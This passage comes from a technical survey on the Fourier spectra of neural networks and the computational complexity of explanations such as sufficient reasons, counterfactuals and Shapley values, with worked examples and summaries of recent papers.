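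For a parity of ten features, the product is a parity of nine or eleven features, and the correlations are 0.00029 and 0.00024. These are too small and too close together to tell apart with a realistic sample. This fits the lower bounds for learning parities from averages. In 2025, Itamar Shoshani and Ohad Shamir proved that gradient descent on networks with one hidden layer cannot learn any fixed parity above a minimum size. Abbe and colleagues proved a related limit for functions with very low noise stability. When irrelevant features are added to such a function, a fully connected network of polynomial size cannot learn it in polynomial time by gradient descent with slightly noisy steps.

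These limits apply to learning from scratch. Someone could still set a network's weights by hand to compute a large parity, or train it on intermediate steps, so an auditor who did not train the model cannot rely on these limits.

### The staircase condition

Terms that involve large sets of variables are much easier to learn when the target also contains terms on smaller sets that lead up to them. In x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, for example, a network can learn the terms one after another, much as boosted trees do. Abbe and others introduced this staircase property in 2021.

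A more general version, the merged-staircase property, holds when the sets with nonzero coefficients can be ordered so that each set adds at most one new feature. Abbe, Enric Boix-Adsera and Theodor Misiakiewicz showed in 2022 that this condition is necessary and nearly sufficient for two-layer networks to learn functions of a few features efficiently with a standard form of gradient descent. A function's leap measures how far it is from meeting this condition. The leap is the largest number of new features that any set adds, using the order that makes this number smallest.

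| function | steps | leap |
|---|---|---|
| loan rule | x₁, x₂, x₃, then x₁x₂x₃ | 1 |
| ten required conditions | single features, then all larger sets | 1 |
| x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | one new feature, then two, then three | 3 |
| parity of four features | all four at once | 4 |

The network of Cornacchia and colleagues stalled on the third function under uniform inputs. The condition depends only on which coefficients are nonzero, so it can hold even when the coefficients are too small to be useful, as they are with ten required conditions.

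The staircase condition is looser than the hierarchy that ProxySPEX relies on. The loan rule satisfies the condition even though it has a triple term and none of the pairs within that triple. Still, if networks learn large interactions mainly by building on smaller ones, their spectra should often contain both. This may be why Butler and colleagues found that nearly all large interactions in a review classifier and an image-matching model could be built up one feature at a time. However, the condition describes the target, and a network trained long enough to make a larger leap need not have such a hierarchy.

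### Expanding an output over a layer's neurons

*Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* (Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan, 2025) applies the same analysis inside the network, treating each neuron in a layer as a bit that is +1 when the neuron is active and −1 otherwise. The rest of the network then maps each pattern of active neurons to an output, and a large Fourier coefficient on a set of neurons suggests that they affect the output together.

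Most patterns never occur on real inputs, so their method, ActSpec, sets the function to 0 on those patterns. It then searches for large coefficients with a version of the Goldreich–Levin algorithm. Reing and colleagues illustrate a difficulty with five neurons that show only four of the 32 possible patterns:

| neurons 1 and 2 | neurons 3 and 4 | neuron 5 | output |
|---|---|---|---|
| both active | both active | active | +1 |
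| only neuron 1 active | both inactive | active | −1 |
| only neuron 2 active | both inactive | active | −1 |
| both inactive | both active | active | +1 |

Neuron 3, neuron 4, the parity of neurons 1 and 2, and the parity of all five neurons each predict the output. In total, eight sets, including these four, match the output on every pattern and have the same coefficient, 4/32. ActSpec therefore adds a neuron to a set only if that neuron is not redundant with the ones already there.

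The filter shortens the list but cannot show which of neurons 3 and 4 the network uses. The same problem arises with two features that always agree. Restricting the patterns also removes the guarantee that the search relies on, which is that only a few parities can correlate strongly with the output. In this example, eight parities have a correlation of 1 over the observed patterns. Reing and colleagues give a running time proportional to the number of large coefficients, so it can be exponential unless the filter removes most of them.

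ActSpec exactly matched the true influences in networks that compute a known function of four bits, even after an input that never changed was added. Other attribution methods gave that constant input substantial credit. With 96 random inputs added and 1,000 samples, ActSpec's distance from the true influences was 0.04, compared with 0.25 to 0.70 for the other methods. With 50 samples, it was 0.19, compared with 0.25 to 0.69. The test favours ActSpec because ActSpec estimates influence, while most of the other methods, such as Shapley values, measure something else.

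On a network that classifies handwritten digits, ActSpec picked out the inner bar that distinguishes an 8 from a 0. It also found smaller sets of neurons in networks trained with more dropout, which switches off random neurons during training.

The largest test, by Reing and colleagues, used a version of the transformer RoBERTa trained to classify emotions in text. In one layer, ActSpec found sets of up to four neurons. For 32.4% of 6,400 sentences, changing at least one of these sets altered the classification. It is hard to say whether that is a lot without results for randomly chosen neurons. Changing single neurons had a different effect from changing the whole set in only 0.96% of cases, which is weak evidence for interactions between neurons.

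Recording only whether a neuron is active also discards how active it is. Reing and colleagues report that each on/off pattern in their experiments corresponded to a single set of activation values, but they do not know whether this holds in general. In a layer with hundreds of neurons, the result may only mean that no two inputs in the sample produced the same pattern.

### Conditions for sparse AND interactions

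Studies of masked language models have found few strong AND interactions, as described earlier. Qihan Ren and colleagues gave a theoretical reason in 2024, and put the typical number at 50 to 150 per input. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* restates the three conditions their proof assumes:

1. No interaction involves more than M features.
2. The average output over all masks that keep k features never falls as k increases.
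3. If u(k) is that average minus the fully masked output, then u(k′) ≥ (k′/k)^p · u(k) whenever k′ ≤ k, for some constant p. The output therefore cannot fall too steeply as more features are masked.

The first condition assumes part of what an analyst would want to establish. The film review with "never" and "fails" violates the second, because its average score falls from 1 with both words masked to −2 with one kept, then rises to 3 with both kept. A loan decision with ten requirements violates the third, because u(9) is 0 and u(10) is 2, yet it has only one AND interaction besides the constant. The conditions are therefore sufficient for sparsity but not necessary. Negation and strict requirements, two common sources of interactions, can violate them.

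The way researchers extract interactions also contributes to the sparsity they find. The 2026 paper uses both AND and OR interactions. Together these outnumber the 2ⁿ outputs, so many combinations reproduce those outputs exactly, and the researchers look for the sparsest. The paper also uses only a sample of the words in each prompt as features.

The paper's main experiments followed interactions during fine-tuning, which adapts a trained model to a narrower task. They covered five language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Llama and Gemma families. Within about 1,000 steps, fine-tuning removed many interactions, mostly among larger sets of words. The removed interactions had positive and negative effects that nearly cancelled, and almost none appeared in a second model. The remaining interactions involved fewer words, and in most cases more than half appeared in the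 second model too. With further training, many new interactions among large sets of words emerged as the gap between training and test error widened.

A model's spectrum can become more complicated late in training, even when the task stays the same. Interactions that cancel out on the full text can still affect the output when some words are masked, so a surrogate that omits them can have a lower R².

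### From small cubes to long inputs

Faster computers will not extend exact spectra to many more features, because each added feature doubles the number of inputs on which the network must be run. Pavlov calculated all 268 million coefficients of functions on 28 bits at 1.64 billion coefficients per second, or about 0.16 seconds per function. But running a network on all 268 million inputs would take about three days at 1,000 runs per second.

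The evidence for low degree carries over to long inputs better than the evidence for sparsity. For wide random networks, theory predicts that as inputs get longer, the share of weight at each low degree approaches a fixed value, while the weight spreads over more and more coefficients. No comparable theorem exists for trained networks, and the experiments above mostly trained small networks from scratch on a single rule with uniformly random inputs. A language model, by contrast, learns from natural text, and its value function depends on how the analyst masks words.

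Low sensitivity does not carry over directly either, because it is an average per feature. A sensitivity of 0.05 on 20 bits means a total influence of 1, so at most 10% of the weight lies above degree 9. With 1,000 features, the same sensitivity means a total influence of 50, which guarantees only that at most 10% of the weight lies above degree 499.

SPEX was much more faithful on long film reviews than on DROP paragraphs of the same length. Both experiments used language models, so the architecture alone does not determine whether a sparse explanation will work. An analyst has to test the particular model and task, for example by measuring R² on fresh masks or by using the noise test described earlier. The noise test bounds the weight at high degrees but does not measure sparsity.

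## Explanations that stay hard to compute when the spectrum is known

Most of the effort so far has gone into finding a model's large coefficients. Influences and Shapley values are averages over many inputs or masks, but an analyst who already has a short list of coefficients that reproduces the model's score exactly can compute them in one pass over the list.

Other explanations are claims about every input. For example, "These three answers lead to a refusal, whatever the other answers are" is false if even one combination of the other answers leads to approval. The coefficients determine whether such a combination exists, but finding one can still take an exponentially long search.

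### The largest cut in a graph

A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with edges joining some pairs of them. Divide the vertices into two groups, and let xᵢ be +1 for vertices in one group and −1 for vertices in the other. The division cuts an edge if it puts the two ends into different groups. The product xᵢxⱼ is then −1, and otherwise it is +1, so the number of cut edges in a graph with m edges is

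c(x) = m/2 − ½ Σ xᵢxⱼ

where the sum runs over the edges. This is already the full Fourier expansion. It has degree 2, with a constant term of m/2 and a coefficient of −½ for each edge. Finding the largest cut is nevertheless NP-hard, which means that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Richard Karp put the problem on his well-known list of hard problems in 1972.

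For five vertices in a ring,

c(x) = 5/2 − ½(x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₄ + x₄x₅ + x₅x₁)

Each product can add at most ½, so the coefficients alone give an upper limit of 5. To reach 5, every vertex would have to differ from both neighbours, but five sign changes around the ring would make the first vertex differ from itself. The largest cut is therefore 4, which the signs +, −, +, −, + achieve. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for graphs in general, and a graph with 100 vertices can be divided in 2⁹⁹ ways.

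Averages do not help find the largest cut. A ring of six vertices and a pair of separate triangles both have six edges, with two at every vertex. In both graphs, the average cut is 3, the variance is 1.5 and every vertex has influence ½. If +1 means kept and −1 means masked, all the Shapley and Banzhaf values are 0. Yet the largest cut is 6 for the ring and 4 for the triangles. A model that approves an input when the cut c(x) is at most 4 would approve all 64 inputs for the triangles but refuse two of them for the ring.

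This difficulty begins at degree 2. A function of degree 1 is largest when each feature has the same sign as its coefficient. A k-junta is also easy to maximize when k is small, because its table has only 2ᵏ rows.

### Sufficient and contrastive reasons

A sufficient reason for a decision is a set of features whose values guarantee it, whatever values the other features take. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) gives the example of a college that admits applicants who passed the entrance exam and meet at least one of three other conditions: they have applied before, have high grades or have work experience. Greg passed the exam, has applied before and has work experience, but does not have high grades. His admission has two sufficient reasons, "passed the exam and has applied before" and "passed the exam and has work experience".

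Darwiche and Hirth count a set as a sufficient reason only if removing any element would make it insufficient. Later papers drop this condition and look for the smallest sufficient set.

A contrastive reason is a set of features that can change the decision if their values change while the rest stay fixed. Greg's exam result is one. His earlier application and his work experience together are another, since he would be refused if both were different but not if only one were. A set is contrastive exactly when the features outside it are not sufficient for the decision.

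Influence does not contain this information. Under uniform inputs, the exam has influence 7/8 and each of the other three features has influence 1/8. High grades therefore have the same influence as work experience, although grades play no part in Greg's admission.

These definitions also cover the refusals that flipping one feature at a time could not explain. If an applicant fails three of ten required conditions, each failed condition is a sufficient reason for the refusal. The smallest contrastive reason consists of all three, because the applicant would have to change all of them to reverse the refusal.

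### Complexity classes for explanations

Complexity theorists classify such questions by how easily someone could check an answer. One changed input with a different decision is enough to prove that a set of features is contrastive. Questions whose "yes" answers have short proofs of this kind form the class NP. One counterexample is enough to prove that a set of features is not sufficient, and questions whose "no" answers have such short proofs form the class coNP.

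Deciding whether any sufficient reason has at most five features is harder still, because checking even one proposed set of five is a coNP question. This pattern, "some set exists such that every completion gives the same decision", defines the class Σ₂ᴾ. Under standard assumptions, a program that could get instant answers to NP queries would still need exponentially many of them to solve the hardest problems in Σ₂ᴾ. The class #P contains problems of counting solutions, which researchers believe are even harder.

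*Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) compares neural networks with additive models, which score an input by adding up a separate function of each feature. The table gives the results for features with a fixed, small number of possible values. A problem is "complete" for a complexity class if it is among the hardest problems in that class.

| question | additive model | neural network |
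|---|---|---|
| Is this set sufficient? | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | polynomial | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| What is the smallest contrastive reason? | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Is this feature irrelevant to every decision? | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| What are the Shapley values of the score? | polynomial | #P-complete |
| What are the Shapley values of the decision? | #P-complete | #P-complete |

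With yes/no features, the score of an additive model has degree 1, which makes its smallest sufficient reasons easy to find. For example, the earlier score 3z₁ + z₂ + z₃ equals 5 when all three features are +1. Flipping z₁ would lower it by 6, and flipping either of the others would lower it by 2. The analyst fixes features one at a time, starting with the one whose flip would lower the score most, and stops when flipping all the rest could no longer bring the score to 0. Once z₁ is fixed, flipping both of the others lowers the score only to 1, so z₁ alone is sufficient.

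It can also be hard to tell whether a question has any influence on the same model's decision, although the score has only one coefficient per question and a constant. Suppose a scorecard awards whole numbers of points for "yes" answers and approves at a cutoff. A question worth one point matters only if the points for some set of other questions add up to exactly one less than the cutoff. Deciding whether such a set exists is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete. The difficulty depends on the point values being large. With small values, an analyst can keep a table of the reachable totals, and Bassan and colleagues show that a similar method gives the Shapley values of the decision.

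### Additive networks with interactions

*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) studies models between these two extremes. Each model's score is a sum of small neural networks, each of which takes at most k features as input. If the features are yes/no and k is fixed, running each network on all its possible inputs (at most 2ᵏ) gives every Fourier coefficient of the score. The spectrum is then fully known and has low degree.

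Earlier work showed that when each small network takes only one feature as input, the number of verification queries needed to find a smallest sufficient reason grows only linearly. In each query, a program checks whether a network's output stays within given limits for all inputs in some region. Refaeli and colleagues state that with feature interactions, the problem becomes Σ₂ᴾ-hard for some constant k, the same complexity level as for unrestricted networks.

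The printed proof has a gap because its construction covers only models with a bounded number of features, for which exhaustive search is fast. The cut example proves a weaker result without relying on that proof. The empty set is sufficient exactly when the decision is the same for every input. Checking this for a score built from pairs of features is as hard as finding the largest cut in a graph, so no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP.

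The problem becomes manageable again when interactions are sparse, meaning here that they connect features only in small groups. Two features belong to the same group if they appear in the same small network or if a chain of such pairs connects them. If no group has more than s features, the analyst can work out how far each group's unfixed features could lower the score, for every choice of which ones to fix. Solving an integer program, a standard kind of optimisation problem, then gives the smallest set of fixed features that protects the decision. For constant s, the number of solver calls is linear in the size of the model. A model with few Fourier coefficients can still have large groups. For example, a ring of 100 vertices has only 100 pair terms, but all its features form one group.

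Refaeli and colleagues also propose a stricter definition, strong sufficiency, that works without small groups. It allows an unfixed feature to take different values in different small networks. Every strongly sufficient set is sufficient, but not every sufficient set is strongly sufficient. In the ring of five vertices, each edge can be cut when considered separately, which gives a total of 5, so the method would fail to certify that the cut never exceeds 4.

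### Reasons that hold on average

Explanations that must guarantee the decision for every setting of the other features are often very long. A weaker version requires only that the decision stays the same with probability at least δ when the other features are random. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) treats both versions together and finds a sharp difference between explaining one decision and explaining the whole model.

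For the model as a whole, draw two random inputs that agree on a set S and are otherwise independent. For a yes/no decision with uniform inputs, the probability that they get the same decision is

½ + ½ Σ_{T⊆S} f̂(T)²

where the sum runs over all subsets T of S, including the empty set. In the loan rule, steady income and repayment record give ½ + ½(¼ + ¼) = ¾. Adding a feature to S can only add squares, so the probability never falls. An analyst can therefore start with all features and remove them one at a time while the probability stays above δ. No smaller set inside the result would do.

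For a single decision, fixing another feature can lower the probability of that decision. One example is the applicant who meets the first two loan conditions but has high debt. A random applicant has a ½ chance of approval when no features are fixed, but only a ¼ chance when high debt is fixed. Because of this, removing features one at a time can stop at a set that contains a much smaller reason.

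Bassan and colleagues prove that, under any distribution, the global probability never falls as features are added. When the distribution is a dataset, they can find in polynomial time a global reason with no removable features, for any model that runs in polynomial time. The corresponding problem for single decisions is NP-hard for neural networks and tree ensembles. With independent features, it is NP-hard even for decision trees.

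Smallest contrastive reasons are also easier to approximate for the whole model than for a single decision. Under uniform inputs, the probability that randomising the features in S changes the decision is half the squared Fourier weight on sets that overlap S. For one feature, this is half its influence. A feature adds less to this probability when S is already large, so adding the feature that raises it most at each step works well. Bassan and colleagues show that, with independent features and a fixed dataset, the resulting set is larger than the smallest one by a factor that grows at most logarithmically with the dataset's size. For single decisions, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a bounded factor unless P = NP, even if the dataset has only one row. The global results are about averages, so a reason that holds on 95% of inputs may fail for a particular applicant.

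### Why exact averages amount to counting

Averages are easy to read from a list of coefficients, but an analyst may have only the model itself, as a circuit or the weights of a network. The average of a yes/no decision is the share of inputs approved minus the share refused, so computing it exactly is equivalent to counting the approved inputs among all 2ⁿ.

Exact influence is just as hard to compute. Given any decision f, we can add a feature y and build a new model that approves an input exactly when f approves it and y is "yes". Changing y then changes the new model's decision only on the inputs that f approves, so the influence of y is the share of inputs that f approves. A fast method for computing exact influence could therefore be used to count the approved inputs of any circuit.

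The efficiency axiom leads to the same conclusion for Shapley values with random replacement, because it makes the values add up to the model's output minus its average. In the loan rule, the values ⅔, ⅔ and −⅓ add up to 1 and the output is 1, so the average is 0 and the rule approves half of all applicants.

Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, prove that the reverse also holds for independent features. Let v_k be the sum of the model's average outputs over all ways of fixing k features at the explained input's values. If a feature has the explained value with probability p, change that probability to (p + z)/(1 + z). The model's average E_z then satisfies

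Σ_k z^k v_k = (1 + z)ⁿ E_z

Calculating E_z for n + 1 values of z gives enough linear equations to find every v_k. Doing this twice, with feature i set to each of its two values, gives the Shapley value of i. Shapley values and the model's average output are therefore equally hard to compute, up to polynomial factors.

These explanations are tractable to compute for linear regression, decision trees and sums of trees. They are #P-hard to compute for networks with sigmoid neurons, general AND/OR formulas and, more surprisingly, logistic regression. A logistic regression model's score is additive and easy to explain, but the probability calculated from that score is not additive and is hard to explain.

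Some circuits are also tractable. In a deterministic and decomposable circuit, the inputs to an AND gate share no features, and at most one input to an OR gate can be true at a time. Probabilities then multiply at AND gates and add at OR gates, so one pass through the circuit gives the circuit's average output. Marcelo Arenas and colleagues independently proved in 2020 that Shapley values are tractable for such circuits under uniform inputs. Kara, Olteanu and Suciu show in *From Shapley Value to Model Counting and Back* (2023) that counting satisfying inputs and computing Shapley values are equally hard for any class of Boolean functions closed under replacing a variable with an OR of new variables.

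Correlated features can make explanations hard to compute even when a model has only one nonzero Fourier coefficient. Van den Broeck and colleagues consider such a model, which copies one feature. Deciding whether a conditional SHAP value exceeds a threshold is NP-hard for this model when the other features depend only on the copied one. If the distribution is a dataset, computing exact conditional SHAP values is #P-hard, although computing the model's average takes only one pass through the rows.

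These results concern exact values. Sampling still gives approximate influences at the modest cost given earlier.

### Counterfactual explanations

Someone refused a loan usually wants to know the least they would have to change to get it. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the input that produces the desired outcome. If the size of a change is the number of features changed, this amounts to a smallest contrastive reason.

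*On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) reviews how hard these explanations are to compute. The problem takes polynomial time for decision trees, monotone models and single linear classifiers, but is NP-complete for ReLU networks and ensembles of linear classifiers. Combining a few easily explained models can therefore make the problem hard.

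They also prove that approximation can be hard. A common method minimises the squared distance from the desired output plus λ times a penalty for the changes. For ReLU networks, sums of trees and nearest-neighbour models with yes/no features, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a total within a factor of 2^{p(n)} of the minimum unless P = NP, where n is the size of the model and p is any polynomial. The factor can be this large because λ may be tiny, which makes the total close to 0 for an input with the desired output. The theorem therefore reflects the difficulty of reaching the desired output at all more than the number of unnecessary changes an algorithm would recommend.

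### What solvers manage in practice

All these hardness results describe the worst case. Artelt and colleagues say that a hard explanation problem is not necessarily useless in practice, and that imperfect counterfactuals are often helpful. They call for more research on average cases.

Results on the maximum-cut problem support this view. In 2010, Franz Rendl, Giovanni Rinaldi and Angelika Wiegele reported a solver that found exact solutions in reasonable time for graphs with up to 100 vertices, however many edges they had. An analyst with a pairwise surrogate of 100 features may therefore be able to find its maximum, although this isn't guaranteed. Finding it wouldn't show that the model behaves the same way there.

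Exact Shapley values for neural networks are also becoming feasible at moderate sizes. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) presents VeriSHAP, which avoids running the network on every mask. It groups the masks by fixing certain features as kept or masked, and a verifier bounds the network's output over each group. The method keeps splitting only the groups whose upper and lower bounds differ. At every stage, it has guaranteed upper and lower bounds on each Shapley value.

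Boetius and colleagues tested VeriSHAP on tabular datasets with a limit of ten minutes. The standard method, which runs every mask, ran out of memory above 2²⁰ masks. VeriSHAP found exact values for up to 2²⁵ masks in about five minutes. For one dataset with 2³⁰ masks, it bounded the values to within 1% of the network's output in about the same time. For another with 60 features, it bounded them to within 10% in 13 seconds but did not reach 1% within the time limit. For an image of a handwritten digit divided into 64 patches, it found exact values in 34 seconds because the output was constant across large groups of masks.

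The number of features did not reliably predict success. On three other datasets with fewer than 60 features, VeriSHAP could not find tight bounds. Running time also varied with the type of network. On one dataset, computing exact values took 25 seconds for a ReLU network and 670 seconds for one with smooth tanh neurons.

Refaeli and colleagues tested a method for finding smallest sufficient reasons in additive networks with pair interactions, using nine datasets of 8 to 30 features. Their guarantees covered small changes to continuous features, not every possible value. With small groups, the method found shorter explanations on average on all nine datasets than removing features one at a time did. On German credit data, its explanations contained 31% of the features instead of 66%, and took about 3.6 minutes instead of 51.

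Exhaustive search, which checks every set in order of size, solved all cases in the two datasets with eight features, but only 14 of 61 cases with 13 features and none of 200 with 20. The method based on strong sufficiency solved 199 of those 200, but its sets are not always the smallest sufficient ones. On a housing dataset, they averaged 1.57 features, compared with 1.26 for exhaustive search.

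Computing time rose quickly with the size of the interactions. On bicycle rental data, the method for small groups averaged four minutes per explanation with pairs and 15 minutes with triples. With interactions among four features and groups of up to six, it finished within an hour for only 32% of inputs. Refaeli and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers do not scale to state-of-the-art networks, so an analyst cannot yet use them to certify a sufficient reason for a large language model's answer.
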